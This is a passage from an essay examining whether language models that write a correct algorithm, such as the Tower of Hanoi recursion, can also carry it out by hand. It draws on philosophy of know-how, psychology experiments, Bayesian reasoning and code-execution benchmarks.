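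To justify the exam for models, researchers would have to compare many models that write equally good programs and see whether those that execute longer runs by hand also do better on altered puzzles. Measured gaps between writing code and predicting its output are a start, but they don't answer this question. Until someone makes that comparison, a test by hand is best treated as a test of claim (2). A model that lists all 255 moves correctly has passed that test for eight disks, even if it can't explain why the moves work.

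## The case that knowing a procedure and carrying it out are two abilities

If listing the moves by hand tests only whether a model can execute the procedure, then a correct function and a failed list don't contradict each other. On the third view, writing the function shows one ability and listing the moves would show another, and success at either is weak evidence about the other. Neither counts as reasoning by itself, because a model might copy out a program, or work through its steps, without understanding why they solve the puzzle. Zhang's examples of correct explanations and wrong answers fit this view. So do experiments like those in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), in which Sinha and colleagues give a model the plan and test only the execution. Philosophers debated the same distinction long before language models existed.

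### Ryle's chess player and Carroll's tortoise

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued against the idea that acting intelligently means considering truths about what to do and then acting on them. He imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim he knows. The stupid player memorises them all but may still play badly, because he may fail to think of the right maxim when he needs it, to see that it fits the position, or to see how to apply it.

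A defender of the idea could reply that the stupid player doesn't "really" know the maxims and has only learned them by heart. Ryle answers that this leads to an infinite regress. If every intelligent act required a previous act of considering the right truth, nobody could ever start, because picking the relevant maxim out of hundreds also takes intelligence and would require its own previous act of considering.

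Ryle illustrates the point with Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but does not yet accept (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant (C) that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and asks why it should accept Z now. Achilles then needs it to grant (D) that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later Achilles is still adding premises, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps.

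The Tortoise treats each rule as one more sentence to agree with, and never uses one to draw a conclusion. Ryle concludes that knowing a rule of inference means "being able to perform an intelligent operation". A computer avoids the regress because its circuits carry out basic instructions without looking up further ones, but the text of a program can't carry out instructions for whoever reads it.

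The Apple researchers were in a position a little like that of Achilles, because adding the Hanoi algorithm to the prompt didn't improve the lists of moves. But the Tortoise never applies a rule even once, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to perfect on the 31 moves for five disks. If the model was following the algorithm there, it could apply the rule. Ryle's regress explains why a written rule is never enough by itself to produce action, but not why a model that can act on a rule should fail to do so at eight disks.

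### Recipes, drill and use

Ryle writes that we couldn't define a good chef as someone who cites recipes from Mrs Beeton's famous Victorian cookery book, because a chef's excellence is in the cooking. By this standard, a model that writes the function but fails to carry out the moves doesn't know how to solve the puzzle by hand at that size.

Writing a program is also an act, however, and a model that composes a correct function has shown skill at programming. Ryle makes a similar point about advice. Giving good advice about how to behave takes skills that good behaviour doesn't require, such as abstraction and expression, and someone who has those skills might still behave badly. A model that merely recalled the function is closer to the stupid chess player, whose recitation doesn't show the skill that composing a function does.

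Ryle wouldn't take a perfect list of moves as proof of skill either. He distinguishes drill, which produces blind habits, from training, which produces skill. A drilled circus seal can perform complicated tricks without intelligence. A recruit trained to read maps learns what counts as a mistake and how to avoid or correct it, and can go on to improve on the instructions. A model might have learned its Hanoi moves either way, and the list alone wouldn't show which.

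Ryle looks at whether someone can use what they know. He contrasts the "museum-possession" of knowledge with its "workshop-possession". Suppose someone can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley as part of a memorised list, but when we tell them how far the village of Nettlebed is from Henley, they can't work out how far it is from Oxford. Ryle thinks we would say that they no longer know the distance from Oxford to Henley.

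Similar questions about the Tower of Hanoi can be answered from the structure of the solution, without listing the moves. With eight disks, for example, we can ask where the seven smaller disks are when the largest makes its only move (all on the spare peg), or how many of the 255 moves belong to the smallest disk (128, because it makes every odd-numbered move). A model that can answer such questions about a puzzle it hasn't seen before has used the procedure, and its answers are better evidence of reasoning than a recalled function or a drilled list.

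### The reply that knowing how is a kind of knowing that

Ryle's distinction was widely accepted for decades. Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, rejected it and argued that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. Barker (2024), in *Knowing How and Being Able*, sets out their argument, which begins with grammar. Someone who knows where to see a film knows that they can see it at a certain cinema. Likewise, someone who knows how to pull an espresso knows of some method that it is a way for them to pull one, even if they can't describe it.

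This seems to make knowing how too easy. Hannah, who can't ride a bicycle, watches John ride one, and he tells her truthfully that this is a way for her to ride. She now knows the required truth, but she still doesn't know how to ride. Stanley and Williamson reply that a person can think of one fact in different ways. They describe a man who sees his own reflection with its trousers on fire but mistakes the mirror for a window. He believes that *that man's* trousers are on fire, but not that his own are. Similarly, Hannah knows the right fact but doesn't think of it in the way a rider does, which Stanley and Williamson call a "practical mode of presentation".

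They also need an answer to the regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives one that goes back to Carl Ginet in 1975. People who leave a room by turning the knob and pushing the door act on their knowledge that this opens it, without first having to contemplate that truth. If knowledge can guide action without first being considered, the regress never begins. Stanley adds that if using a known truth were an action that required know-how, using know-how would presumably require it too, and Ryle would face the same regress.

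Critics complain that a "practical mode of presentation" is obscure, or that it brings in know-how under another name. Carlotta Pavese tries to clarify the notion by comparing it to a computer program, in a 2015 proposal that the encyclopedia describes. A program breaks a task into operations that a system can already execute, and combines them in ways the system can also execute. On her account, representing a task practically means representing it through such instructions, which entails being able to perform it.

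Pavese is writing about people, but on this proposal the same text can be practical for one reader and not for another. The five-line Hanoi function is practical for a Python interpreter, which can make the calls, print the moves and keep track of unfinished calls. It is practical for a language model only if the model can do those things too. Olive's rule may suit a model better, because it requires no record of unfinished calls. Writing a correct function therefore does not by itself show that the model represents the task practically in Pavese's sense.

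### The ski instructor

Stanley and Williamson support their view with the example of a ski instructor who, they write, may know how to perform a complex stunt without being able to perform it. John Bengson and Marc Moffett later developed the example. Their instructor, Pat, has taught stunts for twenty years and is considered the best at it, and some of his students have won international medals, but he has never been able to do the stunts himself. Bengson, Moffett and Jennifer Wright put the case to 190 people, and Barker reports that 81% said Pat has the know-how but lacks the ability.

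If knowing a procedure and carrying it out are two abilities, a model could know how to solve the eight-disk puzzle but be unable to list the moves. Defenders of Lawsen's argument could then accept every failure in the Apple study and still insist that the model knows how.

Barker thinks that the example depends on an ambiguity. "Pat knows how to do the stunt" can mean that he knows how *one* could do it, or that he knows how *he himself* could do it. Stanley and Williamson's theory is about the second meaning, but an instructor only needs to know ways for his students to do the stunt. If severe arthritis prevents Pat from doing it, then the students' way isn't a way for him to do it. If he has only been prevented by broken skis, there is no reason to think he lacks the ability. In both cases, Pat is not an example of someone who knows how he himself could do the stunt but lacks the ability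 to do it.

Bengson and Moffett anticipated this objection and compared Pat with Albert, an unathletic scientist who has studied the mechanics of the stunts but doesn't ski. They expect us to agree that Pat knows how to do the stunts, while Albert knows only how one does them. Barker replies that their theory can't explain this difference. It counts a state as knowing how if it could guide somebody's successful performance, and Albert's knowledge could do that too. Barker concludes that everyone in the debate should accept that knowing how to do something entails being able to do it. This seems right about the sense of "knowing how" at issue, although it means the 81% were using the phrase in a different but ordinary sense.

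The same ambiguity affects "the model knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi". A correct function is good evidence that the model knows how one solves it, and in particular how a computer could. It is much weaker evidence that the model has a way of producing all 255 moves itself. Running out of output allowance at move 200, with every move so far correct, is like having broken skis. Circumstances stopped the model, and we have learned little about its ability. But the allowance can't explain a wrong move at move 40, when most of it remained unused.

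Ryle would say that a model that fails at the moves doesn't know how to solve the puzzle, and Stanley and Williamson could say that it may. Once both sides specify what they mean by "knowing how", they can agree that the function supports claim (1), that the model knows the procedure, but gives little support to claim (2), that it can execute the procedure unaided. Their dispute over whether knowing how is a kind of knowledge of facts doesn't change what anyone should expect when the model is next asked for a list of moves.

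Someone can also be able to do something without knowing how. The encyclopedia gives an example from Katherine Hawley, in which Susie tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but Susie unconsciously taps the cigarette packet whenever she smokes, and he can't stand the tapping. Susie can annoy Joe whenever she tries, but she doesn't know how. A model that produced the right Hanoi moves by continuing a familiar pattern might be in a similar position. Its list of moves would be evidence for claim (2) at that puzzle size, but not for claim (1).

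### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the speaker's use of it with limited memory and attention. His best-known evidence concerns clauses nested inside one another. "The rat the cat killed ate the malt" is slightly awkward but clear. It follows a rule of English that lets a clause about the rat come straight after "the rat". Applying the same rule to "the cat" gives "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt." Most people lose track of this sentence, but with a pencil and some brackets they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat killed the rat, and the rat ate the malt.

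Chomsky's explanation is that people know a rule with no limit on its depth, but run out of memory for the clauses they have not finished. Each unfinished clause has to wait for its verb, much as each call of the recursive function for the Tower of Hanoi has to wait for the calls inside it. A defender of language models can say that the models have also mastered the rule and are only hitting a limit on performance.

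Such a defender has to identify the limit and show that performance improves when it is lifted. Linguists can do this for nested clauses, which people handle better when they can bracket them on paper. Neither memory nor space is an obvious limit for the models, since they can write down each position and most of them failed with much of their allowance unused. There may be some other limit, but unless the defender specifies it, no failure could count as evidence against the claim that a model has the competence.

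The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He argues that a difference in behaviour shows a difference in underlying capacity only if the test is fair to both sides, because people and machines work under different constraints. A test of Hanoi moves could be unfair in either direction. A person with real disks can see the pegs at all times and undo a mistake, while a model that has to submit one complete list can't. But the model, unlike a person, doesn't get bored or tired after 200 moves.

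Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), describe two mistakes about language models. The first is to overlook incidental obstacles that keep a competent model from performing well. The second is to dismiss a competence because the model achieves it by a strategy that people wouldn't use. A critic would make the second mistake by refusing credit for 255 correct moves because the network had used the binary rule instead of the recursion. Using the binary rule would be a reason to doubt claim (4), about the form of the internal computation, but not claim (2).

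Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin's *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) says, roughly, that a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it tried. "Tried" need not imply that the model has wishes or makes an effort. The condition separates failing at a task from doing some other task.

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, the made-up list that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave Chan is little evidence of whether the model could have produced a correct one, because the model wasn't trying to. But the requirement that a model be trying could easily become an excuse if people decided that a model hadn't tried whenever it failed. We need signs of an attempt that don't depend on the result, such as written reasoning that updates the positions of the disks after each move.

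The word "reliably" matters too, because DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% success rate at eight disks is far too high for it to have gotten all 255 moves right by chance, but too low to call reliable. Reporting the rate is more informative than saying that the model has or lacks the capability.

### Stating and doing in people

Psychologists have tried to separate the two abilities experimentally. Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent, in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (1984), asked people to control small simulated systems on a computer. One was a sugar factory. On each turn a person chose the size of the workforce and then saw how much sugar the factory had made, with the aim of keeping output at 9,000 tons. The hidden rule was

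P = 2W − P′ + e

where P is the new output in thousands of tons, W is the workforce in hundreds, P′ is the previous output, and e is a random error of −1, 0 or 1. After an output of 7,000 tons, for example, 800 workers would produce about 9,000. Because the result depends on the previous output as well as the workforce, the same choice can lead to quite different results on different turns.

Practice made people better at controlling the systems but no better at answering written questions about them afterwards. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control, unless they also had to talk aloud while they worked. Talking aloud without instruction had no effect. These results are more relevant to the models than Ryle's chess player is, because people who had learned to give better answers from instruction alone didn't perform any better. The effect of talking aloud also suggests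 that stated knowledge may need to be applied at each step, which is reminiscent of the guided multiplication in Zhang's experiment.

The questions may have missed some of what people learned from practice. Stanley, in a reply reported by the encyclopedia, argues that a boxer who can only re-enact a move and say "This is the way I fight against a southpaw" still knows a truth about how he fights. A written questionnaire would not detect that knowledge. Berry and Broadbent therefore found a gap between control and one way of expressing knowledge, and better questions might narrow it.

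### Amnesia and the Tower of Hanoi

The most famous human evidence comes from a patient known as H.M. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both of H.M.'s temporal lobes to relieve severe epilepsy, and afterwards H.M. could hardly form any new memories of facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand and the paper only in a mirror. He improved over three days of practice, although each day he did not remember doing the task before.

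Neal Cohen and Suzanne Corkin reported in 1981 that H.M. could also learn the Tower of Hanoi, a more surprising result because the puzzle requires more than hand-eye coordination. In *Neuropsychological Constraints on the Organization of Memory*, a one-page summary of such work, Cohen (1984) wrote that amnesic patients can learn the optimal solution even though they may not remember seeing the puzzle or be able to explain their moves. If so, they would be the reverse of a model that can write the function that solves the puzzle but can't list the moves.

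Later studies did not support this finding. The review *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* describes an experiment by Butters and colleagues with six amnesic patients, five of whom had Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. They and twelve healthy people repeatedly solved a five-disk puzzle, which takes at least 31 moves, on two consecutive days. The amnesic patients didn't improve as the healthy people did. Beaunieux and colleagues later found that one patient with Korsakoff's syndrome learned a three-disk version, which takes at least seven moves, as quickly as ten healthy people. Corkin, who had helped to establish the original finding, then worked with Xu to test H.M. himself and another severely amnesic patient. *H.M. Revisits the Tower of Hanoi Puzzle* (2001) reports that neither could learn the puzzle.

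In the same year, Winter, Broman and colleagues (2001), in *The Assessment of Cognitive Procedural Learning in Amnesia*, described an amnesic patient, M.S., who learned little over daily sessions with the Tower of Hanoi. M.S. later solved the puzzle by spontaneously using a rule about odd and even numbers, the kind of knowledge a person can put into words. The Tower of Hanoi is therefore a poor example of a skill that people learn without being able to state it, and the case is some evidence that, in people, knowing a rule for this puzzle can be enough to solve it.

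The mirror drawing result has held up better, but its meaning is also disputed. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, point out that H.M. received explicit verbal instructions each time he did the task and could use them as he worked. In their view, he did not learn a complete skill independent of factual knowledge. His improvement still shows that practice can make someone better at a task without leaving a memory they can report, which is a weaker claim than that knowing and doing are entirely separate.

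### What this licenses about models

The human evidence refutes the general principle that anything able to state a procedure can also carry it out, and it refutes the converse. So without evidence about models in particular, Lawsen's defenders can't infer claim (2) from a correct function, and Marcus and the Apple researchers can't use a failed list to reject claim (1).

But the evidence doesn't show that a language model has two separate systems, one for describing procedures and one for carrying them out. Berry and Broadbent had two interventions, practice and instruction, with opposite effects, whereas a correct function together with a failed list is only one contrast. A simpler explanation is possible. Because a list of 255 moves is longer than five lines of code, a model using one ability, with a small error rate at each step, could get the function right and the list wrong.

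Researchers could look for stronger evidence by training copies of the same model in different ways. If one kind of training improved its programs but not its lists of moves, and another improved its lists but not its programs, this would be good evidence of two abilities. The experiments by Cook and colleagues come fairly close to showing half of this pattern. Their models learned little about running programs from the program text alone, much as instruction alone failed to improve people's control of the sugar factory. Adding examples of runs helped, so training can partly remove whatever separates the two abilities in a model.

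## How much a correct program should change one's belief

Few people can retrain a model to find out whether writing a function and listing the moves are separate abilities. Most have only a function or a list that the model wrote, and must decide how much it should change their belief. Probability theory gives an exact way to calculate this, and the answer depends heavily on which claim they are assessing.

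### Likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the hypothesis is true) / P(observation, if the hypothesis is false)

A ratio of 1 means that the observation is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 counts against the hypothesis. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

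odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 50% corresponds to odds of 1 to 1, and 75% to odds of 3 to 1. Odds of x to 1 correspond to a probability of x / (x + 1).

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can list the 255 moves for the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi unaided, and the model then writes a correct recursive function. A model that can list the moves would write the function with probability 0.99, and one that can't would still write it with probability 0.95, because the function is short and well known. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.04, so the observer's belief should rise only from 50% to 51%.

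Suppose instead that the model supplies a list of moves, and a simulator confirms all 255. An able model would manage this with probability 0.9, since it might still make a mistake. An unable model would manage it with probability 0.01, since it might have memorised the list. The ratio is 90, so belief rises to 99%.

The function is much better evidence that the model knows the recursion. If a model that knows it would write the function with probability 0.99, and one that doesn't would do so with probability 0.05, the likelihood ratio is about 20, which raises a belief of 50% to 95%. A failed list of moves is only weak evidence that the model doesn't know the recursion, because at 255 moves a model that knows it might fail with probability 0.9, and one that doesn't with probability 0.99.

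| Observation | Claim | Probability if true | Probability if false | Ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function | Can list 255 moves | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 51% |
| Correct list | Can list 255 moves | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | 99% |
| Correct function | Knows the recursion | 0.99 | 0.05 | 20 | 95% |
| Failed list | Knows the recursion | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 48% |

The 0.95 in the first row has some experimental support, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 both wrote the function for Lawsen but became unreliable at listing moves at around eight disks. A proper estimate would require sorting many models by whether they can list the moves and counting how many in each group write the function. Measurements of how often models correctly predict the output of their own code come close to this. If every model writes the function, the ratio is 1.

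A test that nearly everyone passes can still be informative when someone fails it. With the same invented numbers, if a model could not write the function, the ratio for the claim that it can list the moves would be 0.01 / 0.05, or 0.2, and belief in that claim would fall from 50% to 17%.

Two people can also agree on the ratio and end up with different beliefs. Someone who initially gave only a 10% chance that the model knows the recursion would be at 69% after seeing the function, not 95%. Asking for the function again in another programming language wouldn't settle their disagreement, because a model that recited it in Python could probably translate it into Lua. The ratios from two answers can be multiplied only when the answers are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true.

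### How recall changes the ratio

The 95% belief that the model knows the recursion depends almost entirely on the 0.05, the chance that a model without that knowledge would write a correct function anyway. For the Tower of Hanoi, 0.05 is probably too low. One reader, responding on Hugging Face to Lawsen's paper (also titled *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*), wrote that the code is in the training data "10 times over". Shojaee and colleagues at Apple make the same objection more cautiously, and much of their disagreement with Lawsen is about this probability. If it is 0.5, the ratio falls to about 2 and belief reaches only 66%. If it is 0.9, the ratio is 1.1 and belief reaches only 52%, so the function is very weak evidence of knowledge.

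A puzzle's fame doesn't settle how likely a model is to write a correct program from memory, because a model can't reproduce everything it has read. But a tester can make this less likely by changing the puzzle. For example, the tester can change the Tower of Hanoi so that a disk may only move between neighbouring pegs and the stack has to go from one end peg to the other. The standard function now makes illegal moves. A correct one has to move the smaller disks to the far peg, the largest to the middle, the smaller disks back to the starting peg, the largest to the far peg, and then the smaller disks on top of it. This function calls itself three times instead of twice, and eight disks take 6,560 moves instead of 255.

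A model that understands why the original recursion works could probably find this function, but one that can only recite the recursion could not. Success would therefore be strong evidence that the model has this knowledge, while failure would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the altered puzzle is also harder. The neighbouring-pegs rule is a well-known variant, so a careful tester would choose a more obscure one.

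### Early tests with altered problems

*Programming Puzzles* (Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues, 2021) gave models short Python programs that check an answer, and asked for code that produces an answer the check accepts. One of these programs checked a list of moves for the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi without naming the puzzle. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on large amounts of public code, solved it in about 0.03% of attempts. Codex had evidently recognised the puzzle, because one solution included a comment linking to a nonexistent section of Wikipedia's Tower of Hanoi article. But its code resembled Wikipedia's only in its general approach, since it had to return the moves in the format the check required.

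The researchers then renamed the variable `num_disks` to `n` and deleted the error message "bigger disk on top". Codex no longer solved the puzzle. They suggest that the changes weakened the association with the Tower of Hanoi, which would mean that Codex could adapt a solution it recognised but not derive one from the rules.

That explanation is plausible, but the failure may be only weak evidence for it because the original success rate was so low. Even if the names made no difference, 1,000 attempts at a 0.03% success rate would all fail about 74% of the time. Schuster and colleagues don't report how many attempts they made with the renamed version.

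Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered familiar rules more systematically, in eleven kinds of task. For programming, they invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that it counts positions in a list from 1 instead of 0, so item 1 of the list a, b, c is a rather than b. They asked models to write programs in both languages for a standard set of 164 problems. For 53 of these, the original Python solution would fail the tests under ThonPy's rule. GPT-4 solved 82.5% of those 53 in Python on its first attempt, but only 40.5% in ThonPy.

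A model that only recited the original solutions would have scored zero on those 53 problems in ThonPy, so the 40.5% is good evidence that GPT-4 could adapt its programs. The drop from 82.5% shows that its success in Python depended partly on the usual rule. Failure to understand the new rule probably explains only some of the drop, because GPT-4 answered 78% of simple questions about the rule correctly when answering directly and 91% when reasoning step by step. GPT-3.5 answered only about a quarter of those questions correctly, so its poor ThonPy programs are much harder to interpret.

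Accuracy also depended on how common the rule was. When asked to add two-digit numbers and give only the answer, GPT-4 was right every time in base 10, 82.3% of the time in base 8, and 23.4% of the time in base 9. Base 9 is closer to base 10, but base 8 appears far more often in writing about computers, so training data seems to explain part of the difference. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%, so its low scores don't show that it was unable to learn base 9.

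Wu and colleagues don't regard reasoning and reciting as mutually exclusive. In most tasks, the models that did better under the usual rules also did better under the altered ones, so success under the usual rules was some evidence of a skill that transfers. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that an altered task may simply be harder.

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) makes that point about another altered task, in which models complete patterns of letters from a shuffled alphabet. The paper attributes poor results on this task to a specific difficulty with counting positions in a list, whereas critics had taken them as a sign that models succeed only on problems similar to their training data. A similar difficulty with positions could explain some of the ThonPy errors, because experienced programmers also make mistakes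 when every position shifts by one.

### Later tests

These experiments used models from 2021 and 2023, which today's models far surpass. In later tests the general pattern was the same, but the kind of alteration mattered a great deal.

Changing the form of a problem often has little effect on models' accuracy. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) altered programming problems without changing their meaning and found that most models were fairly insensitive to this on most benchmarks. The exception was MBPP, a set of basic Python problems that models may have seen in training. *RepoReasoner* (2026) tested whether models could predict the output of code that a program had rewritten into a logically equivalent form. Accuracy fell from 50.8% to 42.0% for Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small model, and from 46.8% to 43.8% for a model of the same size trained on examples of written reasoning. Familiarity helped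 both models, but most of their correct predictions didn't depend on it.

Changing what the problem asks has larger effects. *UniCode* (2025) modifies programming problems in several ways, for instance by replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" in a rule. A change that small makes a memorised program wrong without making the problem much harder. Across models, performance fell by more than 30% on average. But the benchmark also combines algorithms that rarely appear together, which can make a problem harder even for someone who recalls nothing, so the average drop doesn't measure recall alone.

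*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) avoided much of this problem by making puzzles easier. It used 25 classic logic puzzles and 149 variants of them, many of which are almost trivial. Leading models released up to May 2025 were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, often because they gave the solution to the famous version. Difficulty can't explain that drop. The models may sometimes have assumed that the user had misquoted a well-known puzzle, but even then they didn't answer the question they were given. Because the study tested answers rather than programs, it supports the concern about recalled code only indirectly.

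Recall can even make a model perform worse. *The Imitation Game* (2026) examined what models write while reasoning about problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. On problems of medium difficulty, models wrote code nearly half the time. The paper interprets this as recalling memorised solutions instead of reasoning, but writing code could equally be a sensible way to approach a programming problem. Another result fits the paper's interpretation better. Compared with a plainer version of the problems, a version with added narrative led to slightly worse results on easy problems but much better results on the hardest ones. If models were simply retrieving useful solutions, disguising the problems' source should not have helped.

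Another way to make a program unfamiliar is to ask for it in an obscure language. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models the same 80 problems in Python, JavaScript and five "esoteric" languages, which were designed as curiosities. One of these, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, and another, Whitespace, consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. The best result in an esoteric language was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, with five rounds of feedback from running its programs. No model solved any problem outside the easiest quarter in these languages.

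Sharma and Chopra mainly blame a lack of training data. On GitHub they counted 684,596 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 86 as Befunge-98. Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because models did better in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck. Brainfuck and Befunge-98 are also difficult by design, and a person who knows an algorithm well may be unable to write it in them.

The errors support this second explanation. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 typically identified the right kind of algorithm but made mistakes in translating it, such as being off by one position in memory. The failures are therefore weak evidence that it lacked knowledge of the algorithms, but they show that a model's skill in Python is a poor guide to what it can write in other languages.

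The newer tests suggest that the invented example's 0.05 is too low for a famous function but may be reasonable for a program that has to satisfy an altered rule. The Tower of Hanoi function that Lawsen requested is among the clearest examples of a famous function.

### A new algorithm

Recall cannot explain a program if the complete procedure did not exist before. In November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. Given a set of towns and the cost of each possible road between them, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of roads that connects every town. "Linear time" means that the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the size of the network, and "deterministic" means that the algorithm makes no random choices.

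Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers already had a linear-time algorithm that uses randomness. The best deterministic algorithm was slower by a factor that grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network a computer could store. Removing that factor was a major open problem for decades. Khanna, Putterman and Song write that the main ideas for removing it were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers then verified the result and simplified the presentation.

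A model that could only recite finished algorithms would almost certainly not have produced this one, so the likelihood ratio in favor of the claim that the model can derive a procedure is very large. The model may well have recalled techniques from earlier work on the problem, but it still had to find a combination that experts had missed for decades. This algorithm is therefore far better evidence of reasoning than a correct Hanoi function.

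A single success like this one is enough to show that a model can derive a new algorithm. Estimating how likely it is to solve the next open problem would also require a record of its failures, because people post the algorithms that work, and an unknown number of failed attempts may lie behind each one.

Credit is sometimes less clear. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), also from November, includes two theorems based on ideas that the researchers developed "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra". Someone who sees only the finished algorithms can't tell how much the model would have found without the researchers, so the paper is weaker evidence about the model alone.

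Even the spanning tree result is almost no evidence that 6.2 Astra could execute the algorithm unaided on a large network. With a million roads, a run takes at least a million steps, because the algorithm has to look at every road in case it is the cheapest link between two parts of the network. The human experts who checked the algorithm couldn't do this by hand either. The model seems about equally likely to find the algorithm whether or not it could execute such a run, so the likelihood ratio for execution is close to 1, as it was for the Hanoi function.

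Nobody needed such a run to establish that the algorithm works, either. A proof covers every network, and a computer can check it if someone writes it in a suitable language. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), another algorithm paper from the same month, comes with files in Lean, a language designed for this purpose. Checking a proof shows that the procedure is correct, whoever or whatever carries it out. A tester would learn more about whether the model can carry it out by giving the model a small, unfamiliar network and asking for every step.

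## Whether models can predict what their own code does

Output prediction tests whether a model can execute a program by showing it the program and an input and asking what the program will return, without letting it run any code. A self-execution test uses code the model wrote itself, which makes it the most direct check on whether models that can write a procedure can also execute it unaided (claim 2). A correct answer doesn't prove that the model executed the program, and a model can even reach one after getting an intermediate step wrong.

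Language models that have written a correct algorithm can execute it themselves almost never or almost always, depending on the model, the length of the run and what the tester asks for. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the failure to do so the "knowing-doing gap" and describes it as a problem for language models in general, which is a broader claim than the measurements support.

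### Output prediction

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) turned output prediction into a standard test in *CRUXEval*. They had a language model write many Python functions and inputs, ran the functions to get the true outputs, and kept 800 functions of 3 to 13 lines. They filtered out problems with heavy arithmetic or many execution steps, so that a good programmer could do each one in about a minute without taking notes.

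One of the functions removes any a's from the end of a string, then any e's. Given "xxxxaaee", the first step does nothing, because the string ends in e, and the second leaves "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", the result of doing the two steps in the opposite order. In a companion task, GPT-4 correctly gave an input for which the same function returns "xxxxaa".

In 2024, GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when it answered directly and 81% when it reasoned in writing first. Later models have come close to a perfect score on the test.

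When models fail to predict a program's output, they usually make the mistake while simulating the run. In *CodeReasoner*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025) read 50 failed answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and found that 47 went wrong in the simulation and only three in describing what the code does. One function replaces letters in a string for as long as the string contains an "a". The model explained this correctly, but then stated that "biec" contains an "a", entered the loop and answered "boic". The correct output is "biec", unchanged. The model also got the replacement wrong, since the rule turns "e" into "a" and would have given "boac".

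### The self-execution test

Most models tested on *CRUXEval* were given functions that a different model had written. *ReMind* (Gao, Peng and Ren, 2025) tested models on their own code. It used GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, with o1 run at both low and high effort. Each of these five setups wrote programs for HumanEval, a public set of 164 short Python problems, and for LiveCodeBench, which has harder problems from programming competitions. The study kept only the problems for which all five had written code that passed every test, leaving 152 from HumanEval and 328 from LiveCodeBench.

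Each model then had to predict what its own program would return for each test input, reasoning step by step in writing. A problem counted as right only if every prediction for it was right. Each model also did this for the other four models' programs.

| Model | HumanEval, own code | HumanEval, others' code | LiveCodeBench, own code | LiveCodeBench, others' code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.3% | 48.7–53.9% | 42.1% | 34.8–40.9% |
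| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.5% | 48.7–55.3% | 48.8% | 36.9–42.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1% | 67.1–89.5% | 57.3% | 50.0–54.9% |
| o1, low effort | 96.1% | 76.3–92.1% | 61.6% | 45.7–57.9% |
| o1, high effort | 97.4% | 77.6–88.2% | 64.0% | 54.9–60.1% |

In one case, DeepSeek-V3 wrongly predicted the output of a function it had written to count the numbers in a list that are greater than 10 and have odd first and last digits. For the list 71, −2, −33, 75, 21, 19, the answer is 3 (71, 75 and 19). The code checks whether each number is greater than 10 before dropping the minus sign to look at the digits. The model dropped the minus sign before making that check, so it counted −33 and answered 4.

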